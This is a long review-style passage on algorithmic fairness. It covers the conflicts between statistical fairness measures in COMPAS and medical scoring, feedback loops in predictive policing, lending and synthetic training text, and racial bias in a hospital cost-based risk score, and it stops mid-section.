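In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests eleven proposed measures on a case in which nothing unfair happens. Each person in a population is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the chance on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could do better.

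In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
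| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Every measure on the list except calibration fails, including demographic parity, predictive parity and equalised odds. Calibration holds because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. The error rates differ because the coins in room A are heavily weighted and easy to predict, while those in room B are close to fair. The conflict here does not come from unequal base rates, its usual source.

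Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of the measures that failed. An obvious objection is that chance put people in the rooms, whereas race affects where people live, which schools they attend and how often police stop them. Hedden accepts this and replies that a single fair case with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't require equal ones. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the unequal error rates in Broward County reflect unfairness. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of it.

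The same effect appears in medical data. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) considers who should have a blood test for diabetes. The test takes some time and causes some discomfort, while early treatment can help a patient a great deal. If the benefit is 50 times the burden of the test, testing is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1 in 50, or 2%, whatever their race.

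The researchers estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 American adults, and applied a suggested threshold of 1.5%. Diabetes is somewhat more common among Asian Americans than White Americans, at 11% against 9%. At that threshold, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans would be sent for a test. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, so the false positive rates differ by 12 points.

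Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. Neither group would gain, because some Asian patients would miss a test they would benefit from and some White patients would have one that isn't worth the trouble.

Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A common threshold applies the same standard to people at the margin, right at the cut-off. An error rate averages over everyone in a group who had the same outcome, including people far from the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the threshold that serves each patient best will produce unequal false positive rates between groups.

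An error rate can also improve for a bad reason. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that police could lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then rates as low risk. If the tool flags 40 of 100 harmless defendants, the rate is 40%. If police arrest another 100 harmless people and the tool flags none of them, the rate drops to 20%, even though the original 40 are still flagged.

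A common threshold suits diabetes testing because the patient who bears the burden of the test also gets the benefit. A defendant jailed because of a prediction bears the burden for the protection of other people. A common threshold still holds every defendant to the same standard, but it does not necessarily make each of them better off. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) accept that wider effects can justify different thresholds, for example if a bank's lending standards could improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

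Putting calibration first can also require an institution to use race or sex. In Broward County, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. About 55% of women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men with the same score, and the women's rate was about the same as that of men who scored 5. A model without data on a defendant's sex may be unable to correct this, and Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for men and women.

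### Calibrated to what?

As the earlier example of uneven policing showed, a score calibrated to arrests is not necessarily calibrated to offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the problem is greatest for minor crimes such as drug use. Because of this mismatch, applying the same score threshold to everyone can hold groups to different standards.

Suppose police catch 80% of offenders in a heavily policed group and 50% in a lightly policed one, and never arrest an innocent person. In both groups, police go on to arrest 40% of the people who score 0.4, so the score is calibrated to arrests. The share who in fact offend is the share arrested divided by the share of offenders whom police catch:

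heavily policed group: 0.40 / 0.80 = 50%

lightly policed group: 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%

A judge who detains everyone scoring 0.4 or more therefore detains people from the heavily policed group once their risk of offending reaches 50%, but those from the other group only once it reaches 80%. The score still passes the calibration test. An auditor with only scores and arrests could not detect this difference in thresholds, because the records omit offenders the police missed. Error rates have the same weakness, since an offender whom the tool flags but the police never catch counts as a false positive.

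Developers often respond by predicting only arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe reflect offending more evenly. This is probably an improvement, but the tool then covers fewer types of crime, and its fairness still depends on an assumption about policing.

Even with a perfect label, a calibrated score can hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and so scores people by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. Suppose half the applicants in one neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. The bank gives them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated because it matches their average risk. It lends only to people who score below 10%, so it turns away everyone in the neighbourhood, including the half whose risk is only 5%. A careless developer could do the same damage by leaving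 out income.

Calibration is therefore easier to defend as one sign of a good prediction than as a sufficient test of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, with a carefully chosen label, and then treating people with similar risks alike. Calibration usually follows, but they regard it as incidental.

### Why error rates still matter

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She describes a mother who finds a live bat in the house with her baby. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. The decision depends on both the probability of rabies and the harm each possible mistake would do.

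Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate for each group. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio is 45/28, or 1.6, for Black defendants and 23/48, or 0.5, for White defendants. A court that cared less about wrongly jailing Black defendants than White ones could produce the same pattern.

Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to investigate why the base rates differ, not as proof of unfairness. Applying the same threshold to everyone can also produce a gap when risk differs between groups, as in Hedden's two rooms, where the ratios are 3 and 1. The records behind the base rates may be skewed, as arrest records can be. They may also be accurate, in which case the score could be compounding an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, for example, a parole board that counts past abuse against a prisoner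 predicts accurately but adds to the harm he has already suffered.

The best reply is that ignoring an accurate predictor can also cause harm. To avoid one injustice, the board might release more people who go on to commit crimes. Their victims would have had no part in that injustice, and may belong to the same disadvantaged group.

The two sides are closer than the COMPAS dispute suggests. Both Hedden and Hellman treat unequal error rates as evidence of unfairness. Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate model, even if it has to use race. For example, housing instability might predict reoffending better for White defendants than for Black defendants, and a model that doesn't use race cannot account for that difference. They still disagree about calibration, which Hedden considers a plausible requirement of fairness and Hellman considers mainly a guide to what to believe.

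Equal error rates also don't necessarily mean that people bear equal burdens. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) find that statistical measures of fairness have no general connection to measures based on people's welfare. They also identify conditions under which equalising error rates is equivalent to meeting a welfare standard, that nobody envies the other group's treatment. Anyone who wants to equalise error rates in order to equalise burdens needs to show that such conditions hold.

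### How much conflict remains in practice

An institution that can accept gaps of a few points between groups may not have to choose between fairness measures. Bell and colleagues counted the mathematically possible combinations of error rates and PPVs, using whole percentages. When the groups had to match exactly, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points raised the number to 199,314. With gaps of up to five points, many combinations were still possible if base rates differed by less than 20 points.

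Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39% are well within that range. Chouldechova's equation allows the combination on the right, with the figure for Black defendants first:

| | COMPAS | A combination within five points |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63% / 59% | 70% / 65% |
| False negative rate | 28% / 48% | 45% / 40% |
| False positive rate | 45% / 23% | 25% / 21% |

A tool with these figures would be right about roughly 65% of Black defendants and 72% of White defendants, compared with 64% and 67% for COMPAS. It would also nearly close the gap in false positives, but it would miss many more Black reoffenders than COMPAS did.

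Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes and an American household survey, for lists of people that met all three requirements within a small margin. They found one for 29 of 32 pairings of an outcome with a trait such as sex or race. One of the three failures was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. Unequal base rates are less of an obstacle when they are near 50%. In data on travel times in New York, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% by race, and suitable lists still existed.

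This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the true outcomes to select the lists. A model given only people's files may be unable to find a list that meets the requirements, and Bell and colleagues leave that problem open. Small gaps can also affect many people. If two groups each contain 100,000 harmless people, a five-percentage-point gap in false positive rates means 5,000 more wrong flags in one group.

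Another way to soften the conflict is to require something weaker than calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a requirement called spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equalised odds even outside trivial cases. But a judge could no longer rely on a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% risk, which is much of the reason for wanting calibration.

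### What fairness costs in accuracy

Equalising a measure between groups usually makes predictions less accurate, but the loss can be tiny. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured this loss in four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases. One, in Johnson County, Kansas, offered mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The others involved housing inspections in San Jose, pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and school fundraising appeals that might fail.

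The researchers wanted each programme to reach the same share of people in need in every group, which means equalising false negative rates. They used past data to set a separate threshold for each group, kept the total number of places fixed, and tested the result on later cases. Without this adjustment, the share of people in need reached by the Kansas models was about 50% higher among White people than among non-White people, and the gap in El Salvador was larger. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and in all four programmes the share of places going to people in need changed by less than one percentage point.

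A programme can move its thresholds and still reach almost as many people in need, because the people near the thresholds have similar risks. Suppose the Kansas programme replaces 50 people whose average risk is 45% with 50 others whose average risk is 41%. It would reach, on average, two fewer people in need, which is 0.4% of its 500 places.

A developer who wants to avoid separate thresholds for different races might look for a less discriminatory model. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. If each is wrong about 100 applicants, 70 of one model's mistakes might be about one group, while the other's are split evenly between groups. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* describes a way to search among models of similar overall accuracy for one with smaller disparities.

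A search for a fairer model may find none that is good enough. In an initial test in Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues compared a wide range of models and found significant disparities in every one before adjustment, so choosing the fairest would not have solved the problem. Combining the best model for each group did no better than adjusting the thresholds of a single good model.

The small loss of accuracy in these programmes may not carry over to other settings. The researchers equalised only one kind of error, and only where an agency allocated a fixed number of places. In simulated data, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that one fairness constraint raised classification error by about 8 to 10%. Another, meant to equalise the share of flags that were wrong, increased that share in both groups. Hardt and colleagues' lender also lost several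 percent of its maximum profit under equal opportunity. An institution has to measure the loss on its own data, and it will still be measuring accuracy against the label, however poor that label is.

### Changing the decision

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that researchers create the dilemma by studying each decision in isolation. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores treats similar applicants alike, but it still passes on the effects of unequal schools. Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that lead up to a decision and the harm to people who are turned down or penalized. For the renter with a dropped eviction case, that could mean sealing such cases and offering landlords a rent guarantee for tenants with low scores.

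The proofs still hold under these reforms. A landlord with one flat and ten applicants still has to choose, and any imperfect method of choosing will produce the same conflicts when base rates differ. But the choice matters much less if a rejected applicant can easily find another home.

Hedden reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. A rush-hour charge for driving in a city falls hardest on poorer drivers, but a government can keep the charge and cut their taxes. In the same way, a government could keep an accurate score and address inequality through other policies. But the people who build a score often lack the power to do this. A software vendor can change its model but not bail law or school funding.

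The conflict remains even if an agency judges its decisions by how much they help people. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that several ways of requiring equally effective help for every group are incompatible. Suppose a housing programme raises one group's chance of staying housed from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 70%. Both groups gain 20 percentage points, but the first group's chance doubles while the second's rises by only two-fifths, so someone still has to decide whether to compare absolute or relative gains.

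*Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* (Brusseau, 2025) argues for abandoning statistical fairness and deleting the academic work on it, partly on the grounds that it confuses fairness with equality. This goes too far, because ProPublica found the disparity in COMPAS by comparing error rates, and a county that replaced money bail with electronic monitoring would need the same kind of comparison to see whom the new system burdened.

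### Detention and extra care

The choice of measure depends heavily on what happens to the people a system flags. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest giving the most weight to false positives in punitive systems and to false negatives in systems that offer help.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, where flags were equally reliable for both, the same figures would be a serious objection to the system if a flag led to jail, but hardly any objection if it led to regular calls from a nurse. With jail, the worst mistake is to detain someone who would have done no harm, and the system does this to one in five harmless people in group A but only one in fifteen in group B. With nurse calls, a wrong flag does the patient little harm, and the worst mistake is to overlook someone who is ill. The system overlooks 40% of ill people in both groups.

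In detention decisions, courts have good reason to give up predictive parity to narrow the gap in false positives. They should do this by detaining fewer people in group A, not by wrongly jailing more in group B, and they would have to accept that more of those released will be arrested again. Lawmakers should decide how much of that risk to accept, rather than a vendor choosing a threshold.

Equal false negative rates are a better aim when a hospital is choosing patients for extra care, and the results from Kansas and El Salvador suggest that it might achieve them with little loss of accuracy. If nurses have time for only a few patients, wrong flags matter more because each one takes a place from someone who is ill. The hospital also needs an accurate record of who was ill. If it uses spending as a stand-in for illness, it will not count patients who were ill but received little treatment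 among those it missed.

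## Feedback loops: models, simulations and field tests

The fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute take the records as given, but a system's decisions often help produce the records that later train it, which creates a feedback loop. For example, a patient who gets little care because of low past spending will have low spending again the next year. Researchers have studied such loops most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol.

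A feedback loop can worsen, preserve or shrink a disparity, depending mostly on what gets into the records.

### Two districts with equal crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem to one officer and two districts. In an illustrative version, crime is equally common in the two districts, East and West, so an officer on patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either. The police start with 60 recorded incidents in East and 40 in West, perhaps because they used to patrol East more. Each morning they choose a district at random, in proportion to its recorded incidents, so East has a 60% chance of getting the patrol. Only incidents the officer finds are added to the records, so the district without a patrol adds none.

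The expected number of new records per day is:

East: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

West: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

New records therefore have, on average, the same 60 to 40 split as the old ones, however long the police collect data. An analyst who checked the forecasts against new records would find them accurate.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, which stand for police records. Each ball drawn at random goes back in, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. In each run, the share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles. Across runs, the final share follows a beta distribution, Beta(60, 40), with a mean of 60% and about 95% of values between 50% and 70%. With only 6 red balls and 4 black ones at the start, the mean would still be 60%, but the range would be about 30% to 86%. Chance findings in the first few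 weeks can therefore permanently skew the records of a department that starts with few.

Sending the officer to a district chosen by coin toss would solve the problem, because the records would then approach an even split.

### A small difference in crime

Now suppose that an officer has an 11% chance of finding an incident in West and still 10% in East. Patrolling in proportion to crime, which is the ideal in the model, would give West 11/21 of the patrols, or 52%, but Ensign and colleagues prove that West eventually gets all of them.

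At the start, West receives 40% of patrols but produces 42.3% of new records (0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044, against 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 for East), so its share of all records rises. When that share reaches the correct 52.4%, West produces 54.8% of new records, so the share keeps rising. At 90%, West produces 90.8%, and the share continues towards 100%. A much larger bias towards West eventually replaces the original bias towards East.

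The proof describes what happens in the limit, and when crime rates are this close, patrols approach that limit very slowly. Each time East's records double, West's grow by a factor of about 2.14, so the ratio of West's records to East's rises by only 7%. Starting from the 60 to 40 split, the police would have to log about 100 trillion incidents before West received 90% of patrols.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the gap in crime between areas is wider or when old records are discarded, as they are in commercial software. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that began with 609 and 379 crime records. They set daily drug incidents at 3.69 and 2.82 and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Based on its share of incidents, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose toward 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

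### Correcting the records

Their correction discounts incidents found where a patrol was already likely. The police keep each incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If East gets 60% of patrols, they keep 40% of the incidents found there and 60% of those found in West. With equal crime, the expected number of records added each day is then the same in both districts:

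East: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024

West: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the same sums give 0.024 and 0.0264, which is the correct ratio. At a 90 to 10 split, however, the police would throw away 82% of what they found. Giving each record a weight instead, smaller where patrols are more frequent, would also correct the ratio without deleting any data.

Reports from residents also change the feedback loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. The table shows where the urn model ends up from the same 60 to 40 start. In the versions that include reports, each report counts as much as a crime found by a patrol, and residents report crime at its true rate.

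| Crime rate, East / West | Source of records | Correct share for East | Long-run share for East |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | Patrols only | 50% | 60% on average |
| 10% / 11% | Patrols only | 48% | 0% |
| 10% / 10% | Patrols and reports | 50% | 50% |
| 10% / 11% | Patrols and reports | 48% | 46% |
| 10% / 11% | Patrols only, corrected | 48% | 48% |

The same loop can therefore preserve an error, remove it or amplify a small difference. Correction depends mostly on accurate reports. If East and West had equal crime but people in West reported it half as often, East would end up with two-thirds of the patrols.

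The correction has a similar weakness, since it assumes that officers find and record crime at its true rate wherever they go. It removes the bias caused by where officers patrol, but not the bias in how they find and record crime there. If crime were equal in both areas but officers recorded 80% of the incidents they came across in East and 50% in West, the corrected urn would settle at a ratio of 80 to 50, giving East 62% of patrols.

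### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested a real algorithm on real police records. PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, had published its method, which borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each small area has a background crime rate, and every recorded crime raises the forecast there for a while:

predicted rate = background rate + a boost for each past crime, shrinking with time

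The software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, with no information about race.

To judge whether the police records were skewed, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population of Oakland, a list of imaginary residents whose age, sex, race, income and home location match census data. They then used a national health survey from 2011 to estimate how likely each resident was to use illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

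The researchers ran the algorithm on police records of drug crimes for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent extra patrols to each area. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups.

These results show bias passing from old records into forecasts, but they don't yet involve a feedback loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% more recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, then fed these additions back into the algorithm. Predicted crime in targeted areas rose further and further above predicted crime elsewhere, compared with a run without the additions. The algorithm therefore responds to extra recorded crime as expected from the urn model, but the 20% was an assumption, and no officer in Oakland patrolled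 according to these forecasts.

Critics pointed out that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it, which most other crimes lack. Critics also objected that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. Parties and nightclubs are also indoors and may be far from home, but this answer seems adequate for a rough map, and the feedback loop does not depend on the map being right.

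The objection about drug crime matters more for the size of the effect. Police mostly find drug offences by looking for them, while victims report burglaries. In the urn model, a system that relies on accurate reports goes only slightly wrong.

### The Los Angeles trial

A randomised trial in Los Angeles targeted the kinds of crime PredPol was designed for, namely burglary, car theft and theft from cars. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which.

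Adding the three divisions together, and adjusting for one division's unequal number of days, gives these totals:

| | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 (41.0%) | 2,164 (40.6%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45.2%) | 2,447 (46.0%) |
| White | 755 (13.8%) | 714 (13.4%) |

The ethnic mix of arrests was almost identical under the analysts' maps and the algorithm's, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.70). This is good evidence that switching to the algorithm's maps did not noticeably shift arrests towards any group across the divisions as a whole.

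There is less evidence from inside the boxes, where the algorithm directly affected patrols. Police made 169 arrests there on analyst days and 326 on algorithm days, and 100 of the 157 additional arrests were of Black people. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the rise to more crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly here either (p = 0.40), but with only 169 arrests on analyst days, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

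The trial also could not detect most of the problems that worried Lum and Isaac. It compared the algorithm with analysts, who may themselves have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino areas, so similar results could mean that both were equally biased. It lasted less than eight months in each division. Because the two kinds of map alternated by day in the same streets, analysts could later use anything officers recorded on an algorithm day, which would hide a feedback loop. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders, which is a reason to want a replication, though the researchers published the counts and were open about the limits. They warned that the result might not hold for software that relied on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

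The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because an algorithm can reproduce the bias of drug records in its forecasts, while a version that uses reported burglaries can do no worse than the analyst it replaces.

### A loop that can change direction

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, made that comparison over a longer chain of decisions. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's crime records from 2019 onwards. They compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older and simpler approach that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. They tested hot spots policing with a month of records and with about a year. A simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood. The next day's forecast used the crimes officers had detected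 and, in half the settings, reported crimes as well.

Over the whole period, PredPol had the smallest gap in average patrol share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of eight settings, and it detected the most crime in seven. But it tended to get worse faster, with patrols becoming more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for hot spots policing with a month of records and three with the longer history. Evaluators could therefore favour a system after a short pilot that they would reject after a longer one.

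Under PredPol, the racial gap widened in four of the eight settings and narrowed in the rest. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the software used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones, including Mount Vernon and Canton, when it used all crimes. Where the gap narrowed, patrols had started out more concentrated in one race's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's, so a longer run might have closed the gap and then opened one in the opposite direction.

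The simulation treats police records as a complete list of crimes, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumes that patrols deter nobody, so it can't predict which Baltimore residents police would over-patrol. It does show that the direction of the bias depends on which crimes go into the software, so the Oakland result does not apply to every city. Too little policing can also harm a neighbourhood. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less crime received fewer predicted hotspots than their true crime warranted.

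### Lending and hiring

Police find some crime almost anywhere they patrol, but a lender sees repayment data only for the people it approves, a problem known as selective labels. It can therefore learn that it was too optimistic about a group, but not that it was too pessimistic if it refuses everyone in the group. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and estimates one group's chance at 70% when it is really 90%. It refuses everyone in the group and never gets the data that would correct its estimate. If it had estimated 90% when the real chance was 70%, it would have made the loans, seen the defaults and revised its estimate.

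Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject. This kind of loop preserves an error without necessarily enlarging it. The policing correction works by reweighting records, so it can't help after a blanket refusal, which leaves none. To get records, the lender would have to approve some applicants below its threshold, preferably at random, and accept the losses.

A badly served group can also shrink. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a model in which a group's future size depends on how many customers stay and how many arrive. If two groups each gain 100 customers a month, but one keeps 90% of its customers each month and the other keeps 80%, they settle at 1,000 and 500 customers. The company then has half as much data on the group it was already serving worse.

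A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome. A high interest rate, for instance, can push a borrower into default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a loop self-fulfilling when decisions produce more of the predicted outcome. In a simulation of a recommendation system, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) started with an unbiased model and let each decision raise or lower the chance of a good outcome by 20%. After retraining, the model overrated one group by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and underrated the other by about as much. Unlike in the urn with unequal crime, the error stopped growing after roughly 10,000 steps, because each decision could change an outcome by only a limited amount.

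### A lending rule that harms the group it favours

A fairness rule can itself start a harmful feedback loop. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a lending system that gives two groups equal approval rates at launch can still lower one group's credit scores over time. Liu, Dean and colleagues worked out when this happens in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018).

In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is:

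75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan is expected to raise a borrower's credit score only if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that probability to be above 80% to make a profit. A bank that maximises profit therefore lends only to borrowers whose scores are expected to rise, so it does not lower a group's average score.

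In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 20 have a 50% chance and 40 have a 30% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Share of group given loans | Repayment chance of the last 20 approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 |

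Suppose a bank with no fairness rule lends to 20% of a group. Raising that to 40% improves the group's average credit score more. At 60%, the score still rises, but less than it would have with no rule, and at 80% it falls. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. If the other group is much larger and safer to lend to, the most profitable common rate will be close to that group's rate, which can push lending to the first group well past the point where it helps.

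Liu, Dean and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Black and White borrowers using the same credit scores as Hardt and colleagues. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity left them about as well off as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and neither rule caused harm. The researchers also prove that equal opportunity is not always safer, because it can lead to too many loans, or to fewer than a bank would make with no fairness rule.

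This is a weaker argument against fairness rules than it may look. The model covers only one round of lending, and a refusal has no effect in it, although people who can't get credit have little chance to build a record of repaying it. The 75 and 150 points are also assumptions. Liu and colleagues find that fairness rules help in a wider range of cases if the bank underestimates how often a group repays, as a lender with selective labels may. Instead of these rules, they prefer choosing the lending rate that most improves the group's scores while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example, that rate would be 40%. This is a sensible aim, but it depends on knowing how loans affect borrowers, which is much harder to measure than lending rates.

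### Models trained on other models' text

Language models can enter a feedback loop without making decisions about people, because their training data increasingly include text that earlier models wrote. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested this effect by repeatedly training language models on synthetic text and measuring the disparities between demographic groups after each round. It used Bias in Bios, a set of short professional biographies that researchers use to study gender bias in predicting occupations.

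The disparities grew well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, even while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was improving. A developer who monitored only general quality would have thought the model was fine or even better than before. The disparities grew most when each model trained on its own output.

The urn is one way to think about this. If 70% of the nurses in the training text are women and a model writes about women 70% of the time, retraining on its output preserves the proportion on average. If the model favours the more likely option and writes about women 80% of the time, the next model trains on text in which 80% of the nurses are women. Real training mixes old and new text, which should slow the process, just as residents' reports slow it in policing. The experiment used controlled conditions, so it does not measure how much this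 has already affected the models that employers or landlords use.

### Loops in deployed systems

Very few studies have tested for feedback loops in systems that people use, and the best of them document only part of a loop. The 2025 and 2026 studies on Baltimore, credit, recommendations and synthetic text are simulations and controlled experiments.

The closest study of a deployed system is *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), which examined PredPol in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes that the software used, which moved many of the boxes that officers were told to patrol. The software kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes but did not send them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar ones that they would have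 been told to patrol without the change.

Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion over whom to stop. Racial disparities in arrests also grew. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of White people fell, and for traffic incidents, it was probably because arrests of Black people rose.

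The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, a patrolled area will have fewer burglaries in the next forecast, and the software will tend to send officers elsewhere. The urn model leaves out this effect. If the software used traffic offences, patrols would add records and attract more patrols. This jurisdiction's forecasts used serious crimes and reports of gunfire, so the loop probably worked against concentrating patrols, even as arrests became more unequal. Jabri measured how patrols change the records, which Lum and Isaac had to assume, but did not follow the changed records through repeated forecasts.

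Outside policing, Google Flu Trends is a clearer case of a deployed system distorting its own data. It estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches and consistently overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. As Lum and Isaac recount, many people blame a change in Google's search suggestions, which began to offer flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. Google's estimates then counted those searches as signs of illness. The error was discovered because there were separate figures for actual flu cases.

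Police have no such figures for crime in each neighbourhood, and The Markup reported that predictive policing companies had not released their raw data. To test for a feedback loop, outsiders would need the forecasts, records of the patrols that followed and the data used in the next forecast, over many rounds. A police department could produce much of this evidence by sending a small share of patrols to places chosen at random. Because the forecasts would not determine where these patrols went, what officers found would show whether the software was missing crime in places where it rarely sent patrols.

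## Health care records: scores trained on past spending

Researchers can compare a medical score with patients' actual illness because hospitals have test results and diagnoses, whereas police have no independent count of crime. The best-known comparison tested a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals used it as a guide to how much care the patient needed.

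### A score for choosing who gets extra care

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use a score to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million Americans a year.

Outsiders can rarely examine such a product. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked with a large academic hospital that used one. They had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and the patients' later medical records.

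The model used the previous year's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th.

To test for bias, the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers estimate that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

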